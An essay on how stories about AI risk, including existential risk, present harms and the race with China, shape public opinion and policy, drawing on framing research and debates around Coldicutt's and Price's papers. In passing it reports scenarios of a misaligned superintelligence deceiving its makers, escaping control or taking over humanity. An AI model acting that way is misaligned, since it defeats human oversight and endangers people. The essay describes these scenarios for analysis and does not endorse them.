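# How stories about AI risk shape public opinion and policy

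## What is a frame, and which stories about AI risk compete?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that write, classify, predict or converse in ways that once required a person. Parliaments and newspapers have discussed the dangers of these systems since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People describe those dangers in very different ways. Some warn that a future system could escape human control and kill everyone. Others point to the harm that systems already in use do to job applicants, defendants, workers and children. Many politicians describe AI as a contest with a foreign rival that their country must win.

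Two competing stories about AI risk concern existential risk and present harms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. In the existential-risk narrative, advanced AI escapes human control, or someone misuses it, with catastrophic results. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do or are about to do, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children. In the present-harms narrative, companies and institutions use AI in ways that hurt people now.

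Some critics go further and hold that AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, is itself a narrative problem, as the technology researcher Rachel Coldicutt has argued in an essay. Testing that claim requires separating a story from its subject, because a true warning and a false one can have the same plot. Even after showing that a claim about AI is told with heroes and villains, a critic still has to find out whether it is true.

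### Frames and two kinds of framing

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some of its aspects. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman listed four things a frame can supply: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. In his example, American reporters who used the Cold War frame presented a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed it on communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

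What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman observes that in the debate before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered a choice between war soon and sanctions first with war probably later. Hardly anyone in the political elite argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, and the public had little chance to favour it. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader, which writers on AI narratives often forget. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, by the political scientist James Druckman (2001), draws the same distinction, between frames in communication (what a speaker stresses) and frames in thought (what a listener regards as relevant). A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication changes a frame in thought.

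The best-known framing effect comes from an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read the same story with the options worded differently. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

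A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% of the second group did. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. If v is the subjective value of an outcome, v(200 saved) is then more than one third of v(600 saved), so the sure thing looks better. Describing the outcomes as deaths moves the reference point, so people see losses instead of gains. Then 400 certain deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. (The full theory also gives each probability its own weight.)

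In equivalency framing, a speaker states one fact in either of two logically equivalent ways. A forecaster, for example, could speak of a 10% chance of catastrophe or a 90% chance of avoiding one. Little of the argument about AI has this form. A campaigner who talks about extinction and one who talks about biased hiring software stress different considerations, which is emphasis framing. In Druckman's example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently when a speaker presents it as a question of free speech than when he presents it as a question of public safety.

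The distinction affects how harshly we should judge the audience. Students who prefer A to B and D to C have contradicted themselves, at least as a group. But it isn't illogical to give free speech more weight after hearing about it. Druckman concludes that, a few isolated cases aside, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned manner. A change in poll results after an emphasis frame is therefore poor evidence that anyone fooled the public.

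The effects of emphasis framing are harder to isolate. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports from a review of political framing experiments that about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames and one in ten were equivalency frames. Some scholars want to drop emphasis frames from research because the versions carry different information, so the effect may not come from framing alone. Others reply that politicians and journalists do talk this way, so experiments on matched wordings miss most of politics. This reply is convincing for AI, but the problem remains. If an experiment finds that an extinction story worries people more than a story about hiring software, the cause could be the danger described, the way it is described, or both.

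Framing can also be episodic, presenting an issue through a single case, or thematic, presenting it through a general pattern. A report on a fourteen-year-old who took his own life after becoming romantically attached to a chatbot persona on Character.AI is episodic. An example of thematic framing is the newsroom ProPublica's finding that a risk score used in American courts wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders nearly twice as often as white defendants. People describing present harms can use either kind of framing, but those describing human extinction have no past case to report, so they use an invented scenario, a historical analogy, or a small incident that they read as a sign of something larger.

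Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience, which could more plainly be called prominence. In the study of public opinion, salience usually means how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, whichever side they take on it. An issue can be prominent without being salient in this second sense. A voter may have read a great deal about rogue AI and believe most of it, yet still rank it far below rents and hospitals when asked what the government should deal with first.

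### How a policy story is built

A narrative is a frame in the form of a story. In 2010, the political scientists Michael Jones and Mark McBeth proposed the Narrative Policy Framework, which studies such stories by counting their parts. *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) lists four parts. The setting is the context the narrator treats as relevant, including laws, geography and evidence. The characters are typically victims who suffer harm, villains who cause it and heroes who promise to end it. The plot connects the characters to each other and to the setting. The moral is the point of the story, usually a policy or a call to action.

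A text needs only one character and some reference to a policy to count as a narrative. Something still has to happen to someone, and a researcher who helped settle these minimum parts told Nieman Storyboard that a list or a chronology is clearly not a narrative. Coders can score how much of a narrative a text is by adding up its narrative elements, and they can look for recurrent tactics. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) describes one such tactic, the devil shift, in which political actors exaggerate their opponents' malice and influence.

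The release of ChatGPT shows how the scheme works. The undisputed facts are that in November 2022 a company put a general-purpose chatbot on the internet, and millions of people were soon using it. The three versions below condense arguments common among people who fear a loss of control, critics of the industry, and advocates of national competition.

| | Loss of control | Corporate negligence | Race with China |
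|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A few laboratories trying to build AI that matches humans at every task | A consumer market with few rules for the new product | A rivalry between two great powers |
| Victim | Humanity | Users, and people whose work or data the company took | The country that falls behind |
| Villain | A future system that nobody can correct, and the laboratories rushing towards it | A company that shipped first and looked for harms later | The rival state, with domestic regulators as its unwitting helpers |
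| Hero | Safety researchers, and governments that act in time | Regulators, courts, journalists, affected communities | Engineers, investors, national security planners |
| Plot | Each release brings the uncontrollable system nearer | Profit goes to the company and damage to everyone else | One side has taken the lead and the other is catching up |
| Moral | Test the most capable models and limit the computing power behind them | Make companies liable and demand proof of safety before sale | Build faster and deny the rival advanced chips |

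A reader can accept every fact in the first and third columns and still have to choose between their policies, because the first version supports restricting computing power and the third supports building more of it. The middle version is in tension with both. A liability rule does little about a system that does not exist yet, and people who believe in the race see such a rule as a handicap. People also mix the versions, most often by blaming the race for the loss of control.

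The scheme has two weaknesses. First, Claisse and Delvenne point out that analysts turn policy talk into narratives when they put it in order, and that policy studies have tended to assume these narratives have an almost intrinsic power. The table above is open to the first objection, since few people express everything in a column. Second, the framework is used to study whether narratives play an important role in policy, yet it assumes from the start that narrative is the main way people process information, communicate and reason. Studies that use it can describe stories well, but those descriptions can't prove that stories matter. To its credit, the framework also explicitly assumes that a reality exists independently of how people perceive it.

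### The main competing stories

The most direct comparison of AI risk stories is *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which examines one manifesto from each of three camps. *The Problem* represents the existential risk camp. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that warns of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical AI scholarship, which studies bias, surveillance and exploitation. The paper compares the texts on four dimensions: the future each describes, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and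 how much room it leaves for human choice.

MIRI warns of a future in which a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human survival) disempowers and destroys humanity, either directly or as a side effect. Andreessen imagines growing intelligence, energy and abundance, and sees stagnation and regulation as the enemy. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and the right to refuse a system even when engineers could build it.

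The social orders in these stories differ just as sharply. In MIRI's account, the builders of superintelligence may gain power for a while, but everybody loses in the end. Andreessen puts entrepreneurs at the centre and trusts markets to spread the benefits. On Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, he also often dismisses critics as Luddites or communists, which is a clear devil shift. DAIR asks researchers to involve affected communities from the first idea to publication, and to pay them for taking part.

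MIRI fears the point at which AI takes over scientific discovery and improves itself, an acceleration that Andreessen looks forward to. DAIR denies that technology has a direction of its own and argues that advances should follow community needs rather than markets, hype or what happens to be possible.

The paper's main finding comes from the fourth dimension. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three camps presents the future as fixed unless its own remedy is adopted, whether that is a global off switch for the development of superintelligence, an unregulated market or grassroots resistance. They think this narrows the range of policies that governments consider, and they recommend a pragmatic approach in which officials collect evidence of what AI systems do, run pilots and revise the rules.

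The finding of determinism depends partly on how the term is defined. Every warning takes the form "unless you act, this will happen," including sound ones about rivers and dams, and a writer who calls for action presumably believes that action can work. DAIR rejects the idea that technology follows a set path, and the charge of determinism against it rests on its view that injustice persists when nobody contests it. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that their advice is hardest to apply to a catastrophe that leaves officials no chance to learn from a first failure.

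The paper is also limited by its sample. It analyzes only three manifestos, a genre that favors stark claims, and uses one investor to represent a whole movement. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. They find similar assumptions of inevitability in the policies of the European Union, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, but say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. The manifestos may have influenced the policies, or both may have drawn on older ideas.

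Their three camps leave out the story that AI is a race, which has perhaps the longest record in government. In an early paper on this story, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that the talk can do harm by itself, because people who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and to distrust offers of cooperation. They proposed that researchers describe AI as a shared undertaking instead.

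In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, the legal scholar Claire Boine (2026) traces how the race story took hold. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that is highly prestigious in China, and more than 200 million people watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, while censors forbade live coverage. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme in 1957.

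American writers adopted the analogy. In October 2018 the magazine *Wired* ran an article on an "AI Cold War". In 2021 a commission created by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was unprepared and dependent on chips from Taiwan. Congress then passed a $280 billion package in 2022 that included $52 billion in subsidies for chip factories.

Boine argues that the Cold War story made export controls and investment restrictions seem natural and joint work on safety seem naive. She adds that the story helped bring about the race it described. The Chinese plan never mentioned the United States and appeared when many countries were publishing AI strategies, but American efforts to contain China gave Beijing a motive to race.

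The sequence of events is well documented, but the causes are less clear. The link between the Go matches and the Chinese plan rests largely on Kai-Fu Lee's suggestion. A government can also worry about its chip supply regardless of any metaphor, since one Taiwanese company, 110 miles from the mainland, makes most of the advanced chips. Boine's evidence fits the view that a story drove policy, but it fits almost as well with the view that officials had strategic reasons and found the story useful for explaining them. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (*Science Policy Review*, 2026) extends the argument to the European Union and attributes weak international coordination to clashing national narratives. It recommends looking for narrow technical areas where governments need the same thing.

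*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects both doom and salvation and compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve fast. Rapid change in how hospitals, courts and factories work would count against their view, as would a system that people could not control by ordinary means. Rapid progress in the laboratory alone would not refute it. They recommend strengthening the institutions that absorb accidents and misuse, which they call resilience, and they oppose attempts to confine powerful models to a few hands. Their account makes a thin story, with hardly a villain and events that unfold over a generation. If narrative form is what moves people, it ought to struggle against its rivals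 whatever its merits.

### Are existential risk and present harms two subjects or one?

People in this debate often treat existential risk and present harms as separate subjects. Boine traces the separation to two communities with different ideas of what AI is. Researchers in what she calls algorithmic accountability think of AI as software that sorts people. Their main examples are Amazon's hiring tool, which learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and the Dutch tax authority's algorithm, which wrongly flagged thousands of families for benefit fraud. Their tools are data protection, equality law and human oversight. The AI safety community thinks of AI as systems on the way to matching or exceeding people at everything. It uses nuclear weapons as its main comparison, and its tools are testing and limits on computing power.

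Boine thinks the two outlooks may be compatible, but that each has a blind spot. Her example is the companion chatbot in the Character.AI case, which does not sort people and needs far less computing power than the models that safety researchers watch. In *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI*, Dan Stanley adds problems that he finds missing from mainstream discussion of both risk and progress, including energy use, water use and the low pay of workers in poorer countries on whom many AI systems rely.

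The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in connecting the two subjects by distinguishing decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up from smaller damage, including manipulation, insecure infrastructure, surveillance and the loss of trust in institutions, until a society is so weakened that another shock causes irreversible collapse. On this second path, today's disinformation and insecure software are early stages of the catastrophe, so work to reduce them also addresses existential risk. The argument does not show that such a collapse is likely. It depends on harms reinforcing one another faster than societies repair them, which critics can reasonably doubt. But if it holds even in part, a government does not always have to choose between addressing present harms and addressing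 existential risk.

### Belief, action and policy

A story about AI could change what people believe, including how worried they are and how high they rank the issue. It could also change what they do, such as whether they write to a representative, give money or refuse a product, and it could change what governments do. A story that has one of these effects does not necessarily have the others. Jones and colleagues summarise a Covid-19 experiment in which stories of fear registered more strongly with participants than stories of hope, but neither kind made participants more likely to say they would follow official health guidance.

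Belief is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a story and question them afterwards. They can also measure narrative transportation, which is absorption in a story and which psychologists think makes an audience argue with it less. Random assignment shows that the story caused the differences in people's answers, but researchers need follow-up surveys and repeated polls to find out whether those differences last through a week of other news.

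Questionnaires are a weak measure of action because people overstate what they will do. Records of what people did, such as donations, messages sent, or attendance at a meeting, are better evidence.

Effects on policy are harder still to measure, because nobody can assign parliaments at random. Shanahan and colleagues match experiments and surveys to the study of individuals, analysis of texts and speeches to campaign groups, and archives and process tracing to institutions. Process tracing means following a decision step by step through documents and interviews to see who knew what, and when. *Narrative power in the narrative policy framework*, a later paper by Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2025), suggests using a counterfactual, through an experiment or a comparison of cases, to study the part of power that nobody can observe directly. For an AI law, this means asking what the legislature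 would have passed if the story had never circulated. The best available evidence usually comes from an earlier draft of the same law, or from a similar country where people told the story less.

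## Why do critics call AI safety a narrative problem?

The phrase is the title of an essay by Rachel Coldicutt, *AI Safety Is a Narrative Problem* (2024), in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Coldicutt leads a team at Promising Trouble, a British organisation that works on technology and society. She wrote the essay after a year in which executives, scientists and ministers had often discussed the end of the world. She mainly criticises p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

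### Coldicutt's argument

She starts with the press, writing that journalists find talk of doom compelling "because most technology news is boring as hell" (reproduced under the essay's title on the weblog jmason.ie, 2026). The story of an inventor whose creation threatens everyone needs little explaining because it has the plot of a Greek myth or a superhero film. Shallow or sensational technology stories also take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers, as one of the journalists in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* points out.

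This attention then gives AI's builders authority. Coldicutt calls the rhetoric of doom a narrative trick that hides "a bid for power". Stanley explains how such a bid could work. People behind the technology have promoted both its promise and its dangers, and both accounts describe AI as a force of unsurpassed power and complexity. Its builders therefore look like the experts a government has to consult, whether the government wants to restrict AI or encourage it.

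Meanwhile, Coldicutt argues, present harms drop out of the conversation. She parodies Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a man who asks governments to regulate him now because of how powerful he may become, but who would rather not discuss copyright abuses and misinformation. He reminds her of Dr Heinz Doofenshmirtz, a cartoon villain who announces outlandish schemes to take control of the Tri-State Area, which the heroes always stop.

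Coldicutt wants people to stop "normalizing credulity" when someone with money, power and an impressive title says something extraordinary. She describes a public Q&A in Cambridge with Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to create modern AI. Hinton spoke easily about the networks but admitted that he knew little about politics, regulation or people outside computer laboratories. The audience laughed, but Coldicutt took the admission as a sign that something was wrong with how people understand technology and how the media cover it. The University of Glasgow's *AI narratives* (2024), a short notice recommending her essay, presents social, cultural and media literacy as the remedy, so that audiences can judge the rhetoric of powerful people. Coldicutt also wants to include a wider set of voices, and in October 2023 she organised a free forum in London for campaigners,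 activists and people with direct experience of AI's effects.

### Four claims in one argument

The argument combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Sociological: people who make dramatic claims about AI get more than their share of attention | Counts of whom journalists quote, governments invite and funders pay, set against who has studied the subject |
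| Psychological: they make these claims to gain power or money, or to avoid regulation | Private messages that contradict public statements, or warnings that change when the speaker's interests change |
| Causal: their claims reduce attention to present harms | Experiments, and records of news coverage, spending and laws that allow a comparison with what would have happened otherwise |
| Factual: the catastrophe they describe is not a serious possibility | Evidence about what AI systems can do and how well people can control them |

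None of these claims implies the others. An executive might exaggerate a danger for money and still be describing a real one. A sincere scientist's warnings might unintentionally crowd out discussion of biased software. Coldicutt writes mainly about attention and motive, and only implies the factual claim, through words such as "myth-making". Readers who already think the danger is absurd may not notice that she hasn't argued for that view.

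### Who gets heard

Coldicutt is most persuasive about access. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (2023), an issue of her newsletter, she notes that the press release announcing the British government's summit at Bletchley Park quoted five companies and nobody from a university or civil society. In another issue that month, *Privileged white guys, let others through!*, she writes that when she offered places at her own forum to people the summit had overlooked, well-placed men wrote to propose talks about their own work. One asked, in her slight paraphrase, why he could not book five free tickets for his colleagues at a large consulting firm or prestigious university.

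A press release and an inbox are a small sample, and they don't show why the companies had such good access. Coldicutt herself suspected that the summit had more to do with geopolitics and attracting business to Britain than with the details of governance. If so, ministers might have invited the same firms to a summit on AI and economic growth.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars worked in fields ranging from engineering to literature. They were asked which stories about AI were common, how far these differed from reality, who told them, who appeared in them, and which stories were missing.

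The scholars described the common stories as polarised. Optimistic ones presented AI as the answer to every large problem or gave it magical qualities. Frightening ones were either "existentially spectacular", with machines that surpass and overpower humanity, or "individually threatening", with a machine that takes the listener's job. The scholars all thought this polarisation was unhelpful, and they nearly always blamed hype from the media, science fiction writers or large technology companies. The stories they wanted more of were mostly smaller ones, about gardening, cleaning, care for the elderly, climate models, dating, racism and public services. One participant spoke of a "story crisis". Chubb and colleagues recommend asking who is telling any AI story, in what genre and for what purpose.

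Chubb and colleagues conducted their interviews more than two years before ChatGPT, so the complaint is older than the argument over p(doom). They say that they studied what experts believed about AI narratives rather than the narratives themselves. They also assumed in their questions that some stories were dominant. They conclude that these stories distract and mislead the public, but the 25 scholars they interviewed were in no position to observe that effect, though they could suspect it.

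In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, focused on research priorities. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda this money would support was inadequate. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they wanted more work on "sociotechnical" safety, which studies the risks of a technical system as part of the social systems around it.

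A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute illustrates the same idea with a laboratory for dangerous pathogens. Nobody could design a safe one without knowing what mistakes people make when they are tired and distracted. This is an argument for hiring different experts, and it applies equally to people who expect AI to escape human control, because they also need to know how tired operators behave. Of the related arguments, Lazar and Nelson's depends least on whether talk of extinction is sincere, distracting or true.

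The sociological claim is partly right. Companies and a few famous scientists did have unusual access in 2023, and people with other kinds of relevant knowledge had less. It would take a systematic count to show whether the imbalance was greater than expertise could justify, and the answer would depend on the topic. Hinton, for example, is well qualified to discuss whether neural networks might become hard to control, but by his own account he is a poor person to ask about regulation.

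### What companies write about safety

Company documents are a more direct place to look for a bid for authority. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studies documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen because their chatbots are widely used. The researchers searched each firm's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. By July 2025 they had collected 75 documents, made up of 38 updates about policies, committees and similar measures, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a list of codes on samples of the texts, and one then coded the whole set. Their method, critical discourse analysis, examines how language makes some arrangements of power look natural, so they read for omissions and metaphors as well as content.

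They found that the companies wrote freely about responsibility but were vague about accountability. The companies divided responsibility, the duty to prevent future harm, among themselves, users, governments and civil society. But they did not make clear who would be accountable, meaning who would have to explain harm that had already happened and face the consequences. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", while Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

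The companies also presented themselves as indispensable. OpenAI wrote that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with the technology's effects on society. Anthropic compared testing AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft. Google described a robot barista that throws the cup because it was told to deliver coffee as fast as possible. De and colleagues think such comparisons make AI look enormous and dangerous, but manageable under the right supervision. The nuclear comparison is generous to the industry, since an outside regulator can shut down a nuclear plant. The companies did welcome outside evaluators, but they gave the main role to their own committees and policies.

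All this supports Coldicutt's point about authority. It fits less well with the idea that companies talk about catastrophe to avoid talking about anything else, because they discuss bias, toxic output and misinformation in the same documents as bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers. The companies are vague about who is liable when something goes wrong, which they can be as easily when writing about bias as about extinction.

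The method also makes it hard for anything a company writes to count against the thesis. In one document, Google wrote that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be undemocratic. De and colleagues argue that although this appears to give up authority, calling such cases exceptional strengthened Google's claim to govern all the ordinary ones. They may be right, but if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as evidence that a company is building authority, the documents can't test whether it is doing so. The researchers acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise, and they suggest surveys and experiments to find out how audiences respond.

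Critics also use "AI safety" to mean different things. Coldicutt mostly means warnings of catastrophe, while De and colleagues include any corporate talk of trust or harm. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) use the phrase for a way of discussing humanlike chatbots that treats harm to users as a malfunction or a user's mistake, to be fixed with better engineering or a disclosure notice. They would replace it with a narrative of accountability, in which the harms are structural and outside regulators deal with them. Researchers who fear extinction could fully agree with this criticism, which can apply even to companies that never mention extinction.

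### What motivates the warnings

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes these lines as an example of how not to discuss a risk and offers a careful defence of the people who warn about AI.

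The *Nature* editors and Coldicutt both accuse the industry of using fear, but for different purposes. Coldicutt describes Altman asking for regulation, whereas the editors say frightening talk helps firms avoid it. The accounts are compatible if firms want rules for systems that do not exist yet and few rules for the products they sell. Google's caution about liability is consistent with that. But a theory of motive that can explain both asking for regulation and resisting it needs stronger evidence than public statements, such as internal messages in which executives privately dismissed the danger.

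Many of the people who warn about AI risk have no company to promote. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 and then gave a series of interviews. *Better Call Geoff* (Leslie, 2023) recounts that he told the BBC his chief concern was the risk of "things more intelligent than us, taking control". Hinton was 75, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have, but it's hard to see what the warning gained him commercially. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces a collection of interviews with people who are still worried, including Hinton, the professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI Risks* (2023), a hostile essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, compares their fears to science fiction but grants that "these people are serious, and they mean the words they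 use".

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures. It would be strange for people promoting the industry to demand a pause in its main activity, although one signatory, Elon Musk, launched his own AI company that year.

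Departures can also be ambiguous. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, says that half of OpenAI's safety team left over the company's lax approach to safety and formed a new company. Those people made a real sacrifice for their beliefs, but they also gained a company of their own to promote. The post blames the power of AI companies for both present and existential harms, which is close to Coldicutt's own view.

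The psychological claim therefore fails as a general account of people who warn about AI, though it remains plausible for some executives. For others, self-interest and belief are probably mixed, since people easily come to believe things that make their own work important. Group loyalty also encourages accusations of bad faith. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction to the pause letter as a sign of an "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about existing harms and people most concerned about future ones. In such a conflict, a statement about probability can sound like taking a side.

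### Can an interested speaker be right?

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The origin of a claim does matter when the main reason for believing it is the speaker's word. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

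Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, because it attracts investors, the warning gives the listener no information and the probability stays at 5%. If a second speaker is four times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real, the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. An interest in sounding the alarm can make a warning worthless, but it does not make the warning evidence that the danger is not real. A listener who stops trusting Altman should go back to the estimate supported by the other evidence.

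Drama is no better as a test. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Thiokol, had warned managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if rubber seals in the booster rockets failed. The day before the launch, with freezing weather in the forecast, he and his colleagues argued for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed until NASA officials objected, and then overruled their engineers. His language was as dramatic as anything in the AI debate, and he was right. (Of course, nobody writes papers about the alarming memos that turned out to be mistaken.)

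Price draws a general rule from such cases, which he shortens to "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible outcome, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This can be expressed as a formula in which a precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of the disaster, L the size of the loss and C the cost of the precaution. The threshold for p is then C divided by L, which falls as the loss grows. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 800 lives. At one in 100, the figure that NASA engineers gave for losing a shuttle, the expected toll would be 80 million. The comparison is rough because the aviation figure is the risk of a single flight, and there are about 100,000 flights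 a day, while humanity develops advanced AI far less often.

The rule also affects who bears the burden of proof. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price observes that emergency wards accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He thinks AI is like the emergency ward, so people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden, and he doubts that a journal's editors had the expertise to meet it. He says he is not taking a side on how large the risk is.

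Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI catastrophe. He replies that Boisjoly had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts this in principle but says the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", and that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern.

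That second answer brings back Coldicutt's question, because the claimed probabilities are people's p(doom) figures and she doubts that these deserve belief. Price says that institutions should filter out attacks on a messenger's motives unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice, and Coldicutt would say that hers do. But discrediting the loudest speakers would not be enough. To meet Price's low bar, she would have to show that the probability is extremely small, even after allowing for the independent scientists who disagree. Price's rule doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget between a possible catastrophe and harm that is already certain. The rule also applies to remedies. A licensing scheme might give a few firms permanent control of AI, which would also be a large loss with an uncertain probability.

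Readers who judge claims by their source can judge the critics the same way. Price was formerly academic director at two Cambridge centres that study the future of AI and existential risk, so he has a professional stake in the subject. Coldicutt works for an organisation that campaigns for civil society to have more influence over technology. Her essay also has the parts of a policy story, with rich men as the villains, people hurt by current products as the victims, and a sceptical public as the missing hero. She may still be right about copyright and misinformation, but her factual claim about catastrophe needs its own evidence.

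### Does the talk push present harms aside?

The critics' case depends mainly on the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. If such talk did no damage, the unfairness of who gets to deliver it would matter much less. In *Scientific American* in August 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued that AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They regarded warnings about the end of humanity as industry hype that drew attention away from these harms, and they urged policymakers to rely on research into what AI systems do to people now. The harms they listed are real, whether or not talk of extinction has made anyone less willing to deal with them.

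Some apparent evidence of displacement has other explanations. Companies dismissed staff working on ethics and on trust and safety while talking about distant dangers, but they were also laying off many other kinds of staff at the time. De and colleagues cite a comparison of how large technology companies and the European Commission discuss ethics, in which both often put narrow technical fixes for problems such as biased data ahead of deeper questions about power. If biased data was near the top of the official agenda, talk of extinction had not displaced it.

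Warnings about catastrophe could even draw attention to present harms. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, used the language of catastrophe to raise one such harm in her remarks around the Bletchley summit, an event about catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that she asked whether an abusive partner's threats with explicit deepfake photographs are not existential for the woman who receives them. One speech does not establish a pattern, but it shows that concern about one danger can make an audience more willing to hear about another.

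Price sees no need to choose between present and future risks, and thinks regulators who ignored either would be needlessly limiting themselves. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an earlier version of his paper, he mentions that he and Matthew Connolly made the case for long-term risks in a letter to *Nature*, published that October. He concedes that time and money are limited. An hour of a minister's day or a pound of grant money can go to only one subject, so it's most plausible that one risk displaces another in schedules and budgets. It's less obvious that worry is limited in the same way. Hearing about extinction may make people worry less about biased software, or more, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run experiments to find out.

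## How much did framing matter in earlier debates about new technologies?

Experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's have a long history outside AI, and the older ones show roughly how large an effect to expect from a change in framing. Europe's fight over genetically modified food, a new technology with a frightening nickname, also shows how hard it is to tell whether a story led to a law.

### How large is a typical framing effect?

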